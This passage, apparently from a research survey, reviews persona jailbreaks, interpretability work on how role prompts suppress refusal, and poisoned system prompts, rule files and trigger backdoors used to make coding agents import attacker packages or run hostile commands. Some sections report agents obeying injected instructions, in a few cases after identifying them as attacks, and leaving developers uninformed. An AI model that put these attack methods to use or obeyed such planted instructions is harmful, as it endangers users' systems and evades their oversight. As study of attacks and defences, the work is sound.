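The search on GPT-4o-mini produced a light, chatty character that makes fun of itself. Over 40 rounds, the number of personas, out of 35, that asked for short sentences rose from one to 29. The number that used rhetorical questions rose from three to 21, and the number that included self-mocking humour rose from three to 23. On GPT-4o, the winning persona was a playful, mysterious poet. Self-mocking humour spread from three personas to 30 in that search, but short sentences reached only seven and rhetorical questions ten.

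Neither winning persona mentions crime, violence or ignoring rules. A company could write a similar persona for a cheerful shopping assistant, so a reviewer checking role settings for malicious instructions might see nothing wrong. The persona that evolved when the researchers selected for harm is easier to spot because it describes a charming manipulator who hides selfish motives and a desire for power.

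### Tests from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Zhang and colleagues' search on a 2026 model or tried their evolved personas on an agent with tools, but several studies test parts of the result.

The older attacks now work much less well. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reran 47 published jailbreaks on 50 AdvBench requests and counted only full compliance as success. Shah and colleagues' persona method succeeded on 26% of the requests with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 2% with Qwen3.7-Flash, and none with GPT-OSS-120B or GPT-5.6-Luna. PAP, which had greatly increased harmful answers when combined with Zhang and colleagues' persona, succeeded on 2% with GPT-5.6-Luna and none with the other three models. Zhang and colleagues counted any harmful content as success, so part of the drop comes from *RedDarwin*'s stricter criterion.

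Ma and colleagues then had a coding agent revise each attack using the target models' responses. The revised persona method succeeded 72% of the time on Qwen3.7-Flash, 58% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 40% on GPT-OSS-120B, but still never succeeded on GPT-5.6-Luna. With its full collection of attacks and up to ten queries per request, the same system succeeded on every request with GPT-5.6-Sol, so OpenAI's models were not safe from jailbreaks in general.

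The nearest independent check is *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which used ordinary personas. It tested seven older open models with system prompts based on five personality traits, such as conscientiousness and extraversion. Plain harmful requests never succeeded, with or without a persona. The researchers also prepared jailbreaks against each model without a persona, then replayed them unchanged with each persona. In 18 of the 21 pairings of model and jailbreak, at least one persona raised the success rate. In the most extreme case, the conscientious persona raised one attack's success on Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58%, but it added only four points to a second attack and nothing to a third. Personas could also protect a model, and one cut another attack's success on Llama-3.1-8B from 54% to 2%. The study supports Zhang and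 colleagues' finding that a harmless persona can matter mainly in combination with a jailbreak, but the effect is hard to predict unless someone has searched for a persona that helps the attack.

Personas with harmful traits can greatly increase unsafe answers without an added jailbreak. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) put persona descriptions of about 50 words in the system prompt and sent about 380 harmful requests. With a neutral persona, 4.3% of Qwen3.5-27B's answers were unsafe. A psychopathic persona raised this to 48.3%, a careless one to 47.0% and a highly agreeable one to 10.3%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the careless persona raised unsafe answers from 3.3% to 41.4%, whereas Zhang and colleagues' playful persona had added only one point of harm on AdvBench. The two studies used different requests and judges, but such a wide gap suggests that the persona's traits matter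 a great deal. These results also fit the 2023 results and those for the persona that Zhang and colleagues selected for harm.

There is less evidence on agents. *The Shadow Self* (2026) compared LLM agents whose personas contained no harmful intent. On one measure of misaligned behaviour, agents with personas such as self-first or risk-tolerant scored 21.75%, compared with 17.62% for personas such as public-first or risk-averse. The effect is modest, and nobody had optimised the personas to cause harm. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) measured both refusals and completed harmful tasks in agents with tools, as a test of evolved personas would need to, but it varied the information about the user rather than the agent's persona.

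An agent's persona may also lose influence during a long task. Zhang and colleagues scored only the first reply to each request. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) tested longer conversations and found that models with personas at first followed more harmful requests than models without them, but their refusal rates moved back towards those of the other models as the conversation continued.

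## What a role prompt changes inside the model

A playful persona nearly eliminated GPT-4o-mini's refusals, and a psychopathic one made Qwen3.5-27B far more harmful, without any retraining. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal computations, have begun to measure what such prompts change. Their results bear on whether the role moves the model away from the helpful character its provider trained, or whether the model simply obeys an instruction it treats as authoritative.

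### Activations, directions and persona vectors

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, which a series of layers then updates. The list at a given layer is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers, so each is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern of change in which some numbers rise and others fall in set proportions.

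Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to find the directions that correspond to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then to avoid it, record the activations in both cases, and subtract one average from the other:

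*v* = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

They can then steer the model by adding a multiple of this vector to its activations as it generates text: *h′* = *h* + *αv*. A positive *α* strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and a model's activations averaged (4, 5) for evil responses and (1, 1) for other responses. The persona vector would be the difference, (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Dividing it by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction and a length of 1. A new activation of (2, 1) has a projection of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which measures how far it lies in the evil direction. Steering with *α* = 0.5 moves the activation to (3.5, 3) and raises the projection to 4.5. With *α* = −0.5, the activation becomes (0.5, −1) and the projection falls to −0.5.

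Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that adding activation along such vectors made models misbehave and subtracting it suppressed the misbehaviour. System prompts can also move a model along these vectors. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used an LLM to write system prompts that expressed each trait at five strengths. The strength explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the model's scores for toxicity, empathy and three other traits, but only 34% for hallucination.

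Personas also change more of the model's processing than most other instructions do. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared activations with and without a system prompt in 17 open models. On average, persona prompts noticeably changed 50% of the layers in the 14 smaller models, while safety instructions changed 7%, about the same as a minimal prompt. Usama and Chang see this as a reason safety instructions in system prompts are easy to bypass. However, they tested general questions, and safety instructions had little relevance to most of them, so the contrast might be smaller with harmful requests.

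### The assistant axis

Persona vectors describe single traits. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the main differences between whole characters in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They used system prompts to assign 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 responses per role. They discarded responses in which the model had not taken on the role, then averaged the activations for each role.

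In all three models, roles differed most along a range from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The model's default character, which Lu and colleagues call the Assistant, was close to the professional end. They defined the assistant axis as the Assistant's mean activation minus the mean for the other roles. Steering the models away from the Assistant made them more likely to take on a role completely. When told it was a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally gave its real one, but after steering it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years' experience.

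Lu and colleagues tested whether a model's position on this axis predicts harm. They assigned the model a role, asked it an unrelated question and measured its activations during the answer, then asked one of 440 harmful questions. Roles that moved the model further from the Assistant led to more harmful answers, and models close to the Assistant rarely gave them. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position on the axis explained roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The type of character also mattered. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

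Lu and colleagues then pushed the models back. On Shah and colleagues' persona jailbreaks, steering towards the Assistant greatly reduced harmful answers, mostly because the models redirected the conversation to something harmless rather than refusing. Constant steering also affects conversations that need no correction, so the researchers developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the projection falls below a set level *τ*:

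*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

*v* is the assistant axis, scaled to a length of 1, and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection of the activation *h* onto it. Despite its name, the method sets a minimum projection, *τ*. For example, if *v* were (0.6, 0.8) and *τ* were 4, the method would move an activation of (2, 1), whose projection is 2, to (3.2, 2.6), whose projection is 4. It would leave an activation of (3.5, 3) unchanged because its projection, 4.5, is already above the minimum.

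Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the minimum by comparing settings on the same tests, so the reduction might be smaller on new jailbreaks.

When a role prompt moves a model away from the Assistant, the model seems to keep part of that character. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined Gemma-3-4B as it played a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. In all four roles, the model kept a core of internal features associated with the Assistant and added others. Characters in stories that the model wrote lacked this core. None of the four roles was malicious, so the result may not apply to a villain.

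### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

OpenAI researchers found a harmful character inside a commercial model while investigating emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad output makes it malicious in general. For example, after training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into separate features, each with its own direction. They looked for features that became more active after the harmful training.

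The feature that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in GPT-4o's original training data. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o respond like a comically evil character, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the retrained models.

Role prompts activate the same feature without retraining. Wang and colleagues compared jailbreaks that assign a transgressive persona with other jailbreaks and with harmless prompts. A randomly chosen persona jailbreak activated the feature more strongly than another type of jailbreak 93% of the time, and more strongly than a harmless prompt 96% of the time. The strength of the activation identifies the type of prompt but does not predict whether the jailbreak will succeed. The experiments that weakened the feature used retrained models, so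 they don't show whether suppressing it would stop a persona jailbreak.

The result for retrained models extends beyond GPT-4o. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models and returned misaligned ones almost to normal. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

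*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) links such a direction more closely to successful jailbreaks. In a model trained to be evil, projections on the evil vector were high when persona jailbreaks succeeded and near normal when direct harmful requests failed. But the measurements came from the responses, so a harmful response may score higher than a refusal because of its content, regardless of what caused the model to write it.

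### How roles suppress refusal

A role prompt could prevent refusal by keeping the model from detecting the harm in a request, or the model might detect the harm and answer anyway. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) tested which of these happens in four open models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. It paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and measured how the model's internal state differed between them, both while the model read the request and just before it began to answer.

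When role-play overcame a refusal, the model's internal difference between harmful and harmless requests kept 75% to 80% of its usual strength at the request, but only 9% to 14% at the start of the answer. These figures come from later layers of the three models that allowed a full comparison. When the model still refused, the difference kept 26% to 30% of its strength at the start of the answer. The models therefore still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction influenced the answer less.

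The persona raised harmful compliance less than the other parts of these prompts did. Adding task instructions to a fictional scenario raised it by 53.7 percentage points, and adding the scenario to the instructions raised it by 38.4 points. Adding a persona to both raised it by 12.4 points, although there was less room left for an increase. All of this text was in the user message, so a persona in a system prompt might have a different effect.

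Chowdhury and colleagues could restore refusals by editing the activations just before the answer. But reversing the scenario's effect also increased refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) studied a compliant persona in two small open models. They extracted the persona's vector from the activations just before the answer, added it at layer 20, and sent the models 313 harmful requests. They then tried to restore refusals by removing the activation's projection on the vector at different layers.

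| Change to the activations | Llama-3.1-8B refused | Qwen2.5-7B refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Compliant persona added | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Added, then removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Added, then a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li emphasise the recovery at layer 20, where they removed the persona vector immediately after adding it, so a recovery was almost guaranteed. Layer 22 is a better test because the vector had passed through more layers by then. Removing the persona direction at layer 22 restored most refusals, while removing a random direction did not. This supports their view that the persona acts late, after the model has computed that it should refuse.

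Refusals again fell by more than harmful compliance rose. With the compliant persona, 42.2% of Llama's responses complied and 56.2% were incoherent or only partly harmful. The added vector was strong enough to damage the output, which an ordinary role prompt might not do.

Zhang and colleagues suggested that their playful persona weakened refusal in a way that helped other jailbreaks. Their appendix gives evidence from inside the model for one request, which asked Llama-3.1-8B for a tool that writes fake reviews. They estimated which input words most influenced the model. Without the persona, these were "fake", "reviews" and "businesses", and the model refused. With the persona, the strongest influence came from "whimsical", "cheeky" and "humor", and the model started to answer.

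Zhang and colleagues conclude that the persona moves attention from sensitive words to instructions about style. They base this on one example, which is not enough to establish it, especially since the model still refused most harmful requests with the same persona. They also did not compare the persona with neutral text of the same length, which would compete for attention too. Chowdhury and colleagues' measurements are stronger evidence that models can still detect the harm in a request when they fail to refuse it.

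### A different character or an obedient model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a general version of the first explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. A model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A role prompt could then select another character, along with behaviour that the prompt never mentions. This fits the psychopathic and careless personas well, because their descriptions did not specify how to answer each harmful request, so the model had to infer what such a character would say.

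Activation capping provides the best evidence for this explanation. It reduced harmful answers by more than half, even though the prompt still contained the instruction to play a harmful role. The models followed other instructions as well as before, so a general loss of obedience cannot explain the improvement. But capping did not eliminate harmful answers, and position on the axis explained at most about a quarter of the variation in harm.

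The compliant persona also shows that a model can stop refusing without moving far from the Assistant. Zhong and Li compared the persona's direction with the assistant axis on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The similarity was 0.10 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, so the two directions were almost unrelated. This makes sense because a model can comply with every request and still act as an assistant.

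When the role setting contains a specific order, obedience is the simpler explanation. An agent in a programmer role can carry out the malicious tasks added in *Shadows in the Code* without adopting a villainous persona, and the same is true of an agent following the line Guo and Cai added to lower every score. The large effect of task instructions in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment also favours obedience, although those instructions did more than name a task.

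However, models differ in how much authority they give the system prompt. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models conflicting formatting instructions from the system and the user. The share of responses that followed the system ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96% for the highest-scoring model. Without a conflict, every model followed the system's instruction at least 94% of the time. An honest user rarely contradicts a poisoned role setting, so even a model that usually sides with the user in a conflict may obey the setting.

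A model may also misidentify the source of an instruction. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that models identify a text's source partly by its style, and that style outweighs the official label when the two conflict. Injected text that imitates the style of a more authoritative source can then gain that source's authority. This could help an attacker who cannot edit the system prompt.

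Some attacks probably depend on both mechanisms. Evil Geniuses, for example, combined orders with a sinister role-play. Zhang and colleagues' playful persona is harder to classify. The model replaced flat refusals with jokes because it obeyed the persona's request for a cheerful tone. The persona also made other jailbreaks more effective, possibly because flippant and theatrical characters tend to be far from the Assistant, but nobody appears to have measured this persona's position on the axis.

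### From conversations to agents

Apart from the work on GPT-4o, these internal measurements come mainly from open models with at most 72 billion parameters. The models were answering questions or holding conversations, and none of the experiments tracked a model's internal state while it used tools under a poisoned role setting. Lu and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, although today's agents often run on them.

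Ordinary tasks may move a model back towards the Assistant. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, Qwen played a broker who sold inside information and answered several unethical requests. After some ordinary how-to questions, its activations returned to the Assistant's normal range, and it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated trials. The models also stayed close to the Assistant in simulated coding conversations of up to 15 turns.

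*ContextEcho* (2026) reports that the manner of 23 models from ten organisations drifted during long sessions with coding agents, and that summarising the earlier conversation did not reliably reset it. This evidence concerns behaviour rather than activations, and a drift in manner is not necessarily harmful. An agent that was only obeying an order in its role setting could also write a back door while sounding the same as usual.

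## Poisoned system prompts and rule files: honest requests, bad code

An attacker can more easily make an agent do bad work for an honest user than get its help with a crime. The user's request gives the model no reason to refuse, and the attacker's order can look like an ordinary rule about how to do the work. Guo and Cai tested how well models follow such orders on five tasks: scoring the mood of sentences, scoring emails as spam, comparing decimal numbers, judging logical arguments and finding security flaws in code. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and three DeepSeek models and needed no jailbreak.

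### Plain orders, false examples and faulty reasoning

The simplest way to poison a system prompt is to add a plain instruction. In the code-review test, the added line was a claim that the code contained no vulnerabilities, and the model stopped reporting flaws it had found before. A developer relying on it would get a clean report and have no reason to doubt it.

An attacker can also plant false examples, since many system prompts include a few worked answers for the model to imitate. In one such example, Guo and Cai gave a sentence about a sunny day a mood score of 0.2, on a scale where 1 is clearly positive. If the model handles each request separately, this mainly affects sentences about similar things. In a continuing conversation, the attacker can spread the error by submitting a few sentences that link sunny days with picnics. The model may then give low scores to sentences about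 picnics too.

Faulty reasoning is harder to spot because the examples reach the right answers. One example correctly finds that 9.8 is greater than 9.7, but it does so by comparing the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers. A model that copies this method will decide that 7.18 is greater than 7.8, because 18 is greater than 8. For code review, the faulty examples check only for flaws in how a program creates and destroys its variables.

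Plain instructions worked on every model and task. Faulty reasoning worked best on models that answer directly. The largest reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, sometimes worked out the correct steps, detected the conflict with the faulty ones and hesitated, while a smaller version often failed to follow the faulty method at all. Users could do little to protect themselves. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to think step by step did not help, and in the number task the user had to spell out the correct steps to get the right answer. In code review, the model still went wrong even when the user listed the kinds of flaw to look for.

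The study has serious weaknesses. Guo and Cai's definition requires only that an output change, and it doesn't account for models usually choosing their words partly at random. The same prompt can produce two different answers, so an attack could meet the definition without having any effect.

In their main table, Guo and Cai grade each attack as highly effective, partly effective or not effective. They do not give success rates, the number of test cases or the threshold for each grade, so a reader cannot tell whether the poisoned code reviewer missed every flaw or only some of them. All four of their strategies (they count false examples twice, with and without a continuing conversation) aim to make answers worse. They did not test the more alarming phishing attack they describe.

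### From a shared rule file to the attacker's package

Coding agents can do more damage than a chatbot that gives wrong answers, because developers run the code that the agents write. Most programs depend on packages, ready-made pieces of code that developers download from public indexes. Models sometimes name packages that do not exist, an error called package hallucination. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PackHallu, an attack that makes an agent import a package of the attacker's choosing.

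The attacker takes a useful rule file and adds a short instruction to replace a popular package with his own. He shares the file on a site where developers exchange them. He also publishes the package, which does everything the real one does but also something harmful. A developer downloads the rule file, puts it in a project and asks the agent for a program, such as one that analyses a table of data. The agent loads the file automatically and writes a program that imports the attacker's package. When someone installs the package and runs the program, the attacker's code runs too.

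The added passage is a small part of the text the model receives, making up 139 of 13,826 tokens in one test agent. PackHallu therefore searches for effective wording, much as the genetic algorithm described earlier searched for personas. An LLM criticises a draft, proposes a strategy and writes three new versions. The attacker tries each version on ten coding tasks with a stand-in agent on his own computer, keeps the best five and repeats this for 20 rounds. A run takes 24 to 30 hours on one or two graphics cards.

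The search credits a draft if the attacker's package appears anywhere in the stand-in model's output, including its reasoning. This provides more feedback than checking only the finished code. When the researchers removed this scoring rule in one test, the share of programs that imported the package fell from 83.9% to 57.0%.

Wang and colleagues measured two success rates. The first is how often the agent's program imports the attacker's package, counting only tasks where the agent would normally import the real one. The second also requires the program to run and trigger the attacker's code. In the main test, which used the OpenHands agent with five open models and five packages, these rates averaged 79.3% and 67.7%.

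The researchers describe the first figure as a fivefold improvement on a handwritten injection, which achieved 15.0%. But their results also include TAP, an older automated attack that averages 44.9% when calculated the same way, so PackHallu's advantage over its strongest rival is less than twofold.

The attacker does not need to know which agent or model the developer uses. The table shows how wording the researchers developed on OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder-30B performed against other agent-model combinations. Each range covers the five packages.

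| Agent and model | Imported the package | Also ran the attacker's code |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 81–96% | 79–93% |
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 69–98% | 66–98% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75–94% | 29–63% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.5 | 39–98% | 39–98% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31–59% | 31–58% |

Within OpenHands, models that were better at the coding tasks tended to obey the poisoned file more often. Among agents running the same model, however, those that performed better did not tend to be more vulnerable. The way an agent arranges its instructions therefore seems to affect its resistance.

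The attack worked much less often on larger projects. When agents had to reorganise existing code across several files, the attacker's package ended up in the code in only 18.6% of tasks, and the attacker's code ran in 16.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the surrounding code weakened the influence of the added passage. Another possible reason is that an existing project already imports the real package, so the agent has less need to choose one.

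All these tests had human approval switched off. For safety, the researchers used a private copy of the package index and harmless packages that printed a message. They named each one by adding "_hl" to the name of the real package. A careful developer might notice this, but a real attacker could choose a more convincing name.

### How Claude Code responded to the poisoned file

The researchers read Claude Code's full record for 87 tasks in which the poisoned file contained an instruction to replace numpy, a popular package for numerical work. The attack succeeded in 27 of them. Claude Code cited the instruction as a project requirement in 22 of these, followed it without comment in two, and identified it as an attack but still complied in three.

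Claude Code refused out of suspicion in 16 tasks and silently ignored the instruction in 11. In the remaining 33, it wrote the malicious import, found that the package was not installed, and went back to the real package. Claude Code therefore tried to use the attacker's package in up to 60 of the 87 tasks. If the attacker's package had already been on the machine, perhaps because a colleague had run an earlier program, the import would not have failed and many more attacks might have succeeded.

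### Stealth and detection

PackHallu is stealthy only in a limited sense. The added passage has to be meaningful text, because random characters would look suspicious. But the examples that Wang and colleagues publish are urgent announcements of a compulsory migration, some partly in capitals, and they name both packages. A developer who opened the file would probably notice them. The search also rewarded drafts only for working, not for being hard to detect.

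Automatic detectors still performed poorly. The researchers collected 100 ordinary rule files, made a poisoned copy of each, and ran five prompt-injection detectors on all 200.

| Detector | Poisoned files missed | Ordinary files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | 100% | 3% |
| PromptGuard | 46% | 5% |
| DataSentinel | 49% | 16% |
| PIShield | 21% | 11% |
| PromptArmor | 20% | 34% |

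Rule files are difficult for these detectors because the detectors look for instructions, and rule files consist of instructions. Even PIShield, which had the best balance, would raise many false alarms. If one in every 100 files were poisoned, it would flag about 12 of the 100, and on average fewer than one of those 12 would be poisoned. The researchers did not test the simpler method of checking a program's imported packages against an approved list. Other possible defences are scanning and signing rule files.

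### Earlier attacks through rule files

*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes a precursor to PackHallu, Pillar Security's "Rules File Backdoor". The researchers hid instructions in a rule file using invisible characters, then asked Cursor for a simple web page. The page worked, but it also loaded a script from a site that an attacker could control. In the hidden text, the researchers presented the script as a security requirement and told the assistant not to mention it. According to SC Media, GitHub Copilot also added the script, and neither assistant mentioned it in its reply.

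Pillar's report shows that the attack is possible but gives no success rates. Developers could not see the hidden text on the GitHub page where they review proposed changes, and the text can survive when someone copies the project. Cursor and GitHub replied that users were responsible for checking such material. In May 2025, GitHub began warning users about files that contain hidden text.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured a related attack on a larger scale in *Your AI, My Shell*. Their test system, AIShellJack, put 314 malicious instructions into coding rule files, one at a time. The instructions came from a public collection of security tests covering 70 known attack techniques, such as searching for passwords or creating new user accounts. The researchers removed words that revealed a hostile purpose. They then gave Cursor or GitHub Copilot permission to run commands without the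 user's approval and asked it to reorganise a project's code.

When Cursor chose its own model, it ran commands that matched the attack in 66.9% to 84.1% of cases, depending on the project. On one project where the researchers compared several configurations, GitHub Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, at 41.1%. The criterion for a match was loose, because one matching part of a command could be enough if that part was not routine set-up. But two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole intended action.

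Liu and colleagues also varied the wording for 20 of the instructions. Changing the developer's request had little effect, with 15 to 19 attacks succeeding each time, but the framing in the rule file mattered far more. When a heading made the command a compulsory first step, without an explanation, 17 attacks succeeded. When the file only explained that the command was for debugging, none did. These agents seem to have responded more to the instruction's apparent authority than to the reason for it.

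Forbidding an agent to run commands may not protect a developer, because the agent can still write malicious commands into the project's source code, where they would run when the developer starts the program. Liu and colleagues changed the agent's instructions to make it do this, and the code it wrote contained the malicious commands in 277 of 314 tests (88.2%). They did not check that every command would work.

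Asking the user to approve each command may not be enough either. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight coding agents, whose names they withheld while the makers dealt with the flaws. All eight loaded rule files from the project folder, and seven did so without telling the user. One agent kept its approval setting in a project file that it could edit. Another let the model decide whether a command needed approval, so an attacker could tell it, through an injected instruction, that no approval was needed.

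Lee and colleagues combined such flaws to run commands of their choice on five of the agents and steal data through four, all without the user's approval. These results concern the software around the model. They show that the attacks are possible but do not measure how often a model would comply.

### When a poisoned file has little effect

Not every poisoned file makes code worse. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) wrote instruction files that discouraged safety checks in C and C++ programs, on the grounds that only the part of a program that first receives data should check it and that later checks are bad engineering. One version presented this as a recommendation and the other as a requirement.

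The researchers gave Claude Code and two versions of OpenCode 36 tasks in which they had to fill in missing code, then tested whether an input known to crash the flawed program also crashed the completed one. With the poisoned file, the share of secure programs changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and four of the six changes were improvements. In 30 of 204 comparisons between a program written with the file and one written without it, only one of the two was secure. It was the one written with the file in 15 of those cases, the even split expected by chance.

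The study is too small to rule out a moderate effect. Each agent attempted each of the 36 tasks once per condition, and the researchers could not distinguish a change of five tasks (14 percentage points) or fewer from chance. But an effect as large as PackHallu's would have been hard to miss.

The difference probably comes partly from what the files asked for. PackHallu names one package and its replacement, so the agent can obey by changing a word. A general argument against safety checks leaves the agent to decide which checks to omit, and its training may make it keep them. The researchers also wrote their files with an LLM's help and revised them by hand, whereas PackHallu searched for wording that worked. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so comparing them does not isolate any one cause.

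The agents also differed in what they told the developer. Claude Code mentioned the instruction file in about two-thirds of its final messages. In one, it said that it had added no extra checks because the file's instructions ruled them out, and warned that a malformed input could still cause a fault. OpenCode mentioned the file mostly in its reasoning, which a developer may never read. In 18 sessions it described the file as an attack in its reasoning, but it named it in only four of the final messages.

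Recognising the attack did not reliably protect the code. In three of those 18 sessions the agent wrote insecure code, although it had written secure code without the file, and in two the reverse happened. As with the three Claude Code tasks in the PackHallu study, testing an agent's code is a better check than relying on its stated suspicion.

### Poison that waits for a trigger

The attacks described so far affect every relevant request, which gives the victim many chances to notice them, but a backdoor stays inactive until a particular signal appears. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, built an early version into the system prompt of agents with tools. The models they tested are now obsolete, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest, but it shows how a backdoor can work without retraining the model.

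The method relies on worked examples, like Guo and Cai's false ones. A normal example contains a request *q*, the steps of a plan and a final action *a*:

[*q*, *p*₁, …, *p*ᵣ, *a*]

The attacker adds a trigger to the request, an extra step *p*\* to the plan, and an action *a*\* that uses a tool he controls:

[*q* + trigger, *p*₁, …, *p*ᵣ, *p*\*, *a*\*]

The trigger can be a typed smiley or a phrase unrelated to the task. The model picks up the pattern from the examples and adds the extra step when a user's message contains the trigger. Without the trigger, it should plan as usual.

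An attack succeeded if the agent used the attacker's tool. The success rate averaged 42.1% across 13 models and ranged from 4.75% for Mixtral-8x7B to 100% for GPT-4o. Mixtral completed none of the benchmark's ordinary tasks even without an attack, so its low rate may reflect a lack of ability. A lack of ability cannot explain the 17.5% rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which completed all of those tasks.

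In *PARASITE* (Pham and Le, 2025), the question itself triggers the attack, so the attacker no longer needs to alter the user's message. For example, an attacker could publish a system prompt for a history tutor that answers normally except on one chosen subject. An LLM first writes the prompt, and a program then searches for small changes, such as typos and synonyms, that make the answer on that subject worse while preserving the others.

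Pham and Le tested small models on factual questions and scored how closely the answers matched the correct ones, from 0 to 100. With an ordinary handwritten prompt, Llama 2 13B scored 96.5 on new wordings of the question the attacker had chosen and 85.0 on other questions. With the poisoned prompt, those scores fell to 32.7 and 66.8. The attack did the most damage on the chosen question, but the 18-point loss on other questions could make a user suspicious. Pham and Le did not test code, so it is unclear whether the method could make an agent insert a flaw into only one kind of program.

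### What each attacker must know and control

The experiments assume very different attackers.

| Attack | What the attacker must change | What he must know | What else must happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Cai's system prompt poisoning | The system prompt | The kind of task | Nothing for plain instructions |
| Agent Security Bench's backdoor | The system prompt, the user's message and the list of tools | How his own tool works | The agent follows the poisoned examples |
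| PARASITE | A system prompt that he shares | The question to corrupt, and how the target model answers it | The victim uses the prompt and asks the question |
| Pillar's rules-file attack | A rule file | Nothing about the project | The developer overlooks the added script |
| AIShellJack | A rule file | Nothing about the project | The agent can run commands without approval, or the developer runs its code |
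| PackHallu | A rule file and a published package | A package that the victim is likely to need | Someone installs the attacker's package and runs the program |
| Files that discourage safety checks | A project's instruction file | The type of flaw that suits the task | The developer's tests miss the flaw |

The attacker in Agent Security Bench needs the most control. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they could pose as a prompt-writing service or intercept the user's messages. But an attacker who can alter those messages could put the malicious instruction in them directly, which succeeded 72.7% of the time on average in the same benchmark, far more often than the backdoor. The backdoor's advantage is that most of the attack stays hidden in the system prompt until the trigger arrives.

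Rule-file attackers need much less access and knowledge. They don't have to break into anything or see the victim's requests, and PackHallu's results suggest that they don't need to know the model either. But a developer has to adopt the file. None of these experiments measured how often that happens, although planted files have been found outside the laboratory.

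## Harm from ordinary persona instructions: Grok and other deployed agents

Deployed agents have also caused harm under instructions that a company or hobbyist might write in good faith, such as to be blunt, sound human or stand their ground. The best-known cases involve Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies in public when users of the social network X tag its account. Grok on X is an agent only in a limited sense, since it mostly looks up information and posts short replies, but a change to its system prompt can affect its replies to anyone who tags it.

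### May 2025: an unauthorised edit

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up the far-right conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes such replies to a question about a baseball player and another about a picture of a dog. When users complained that a reply was off topic, Grok apologised and then brought up South Africa again.

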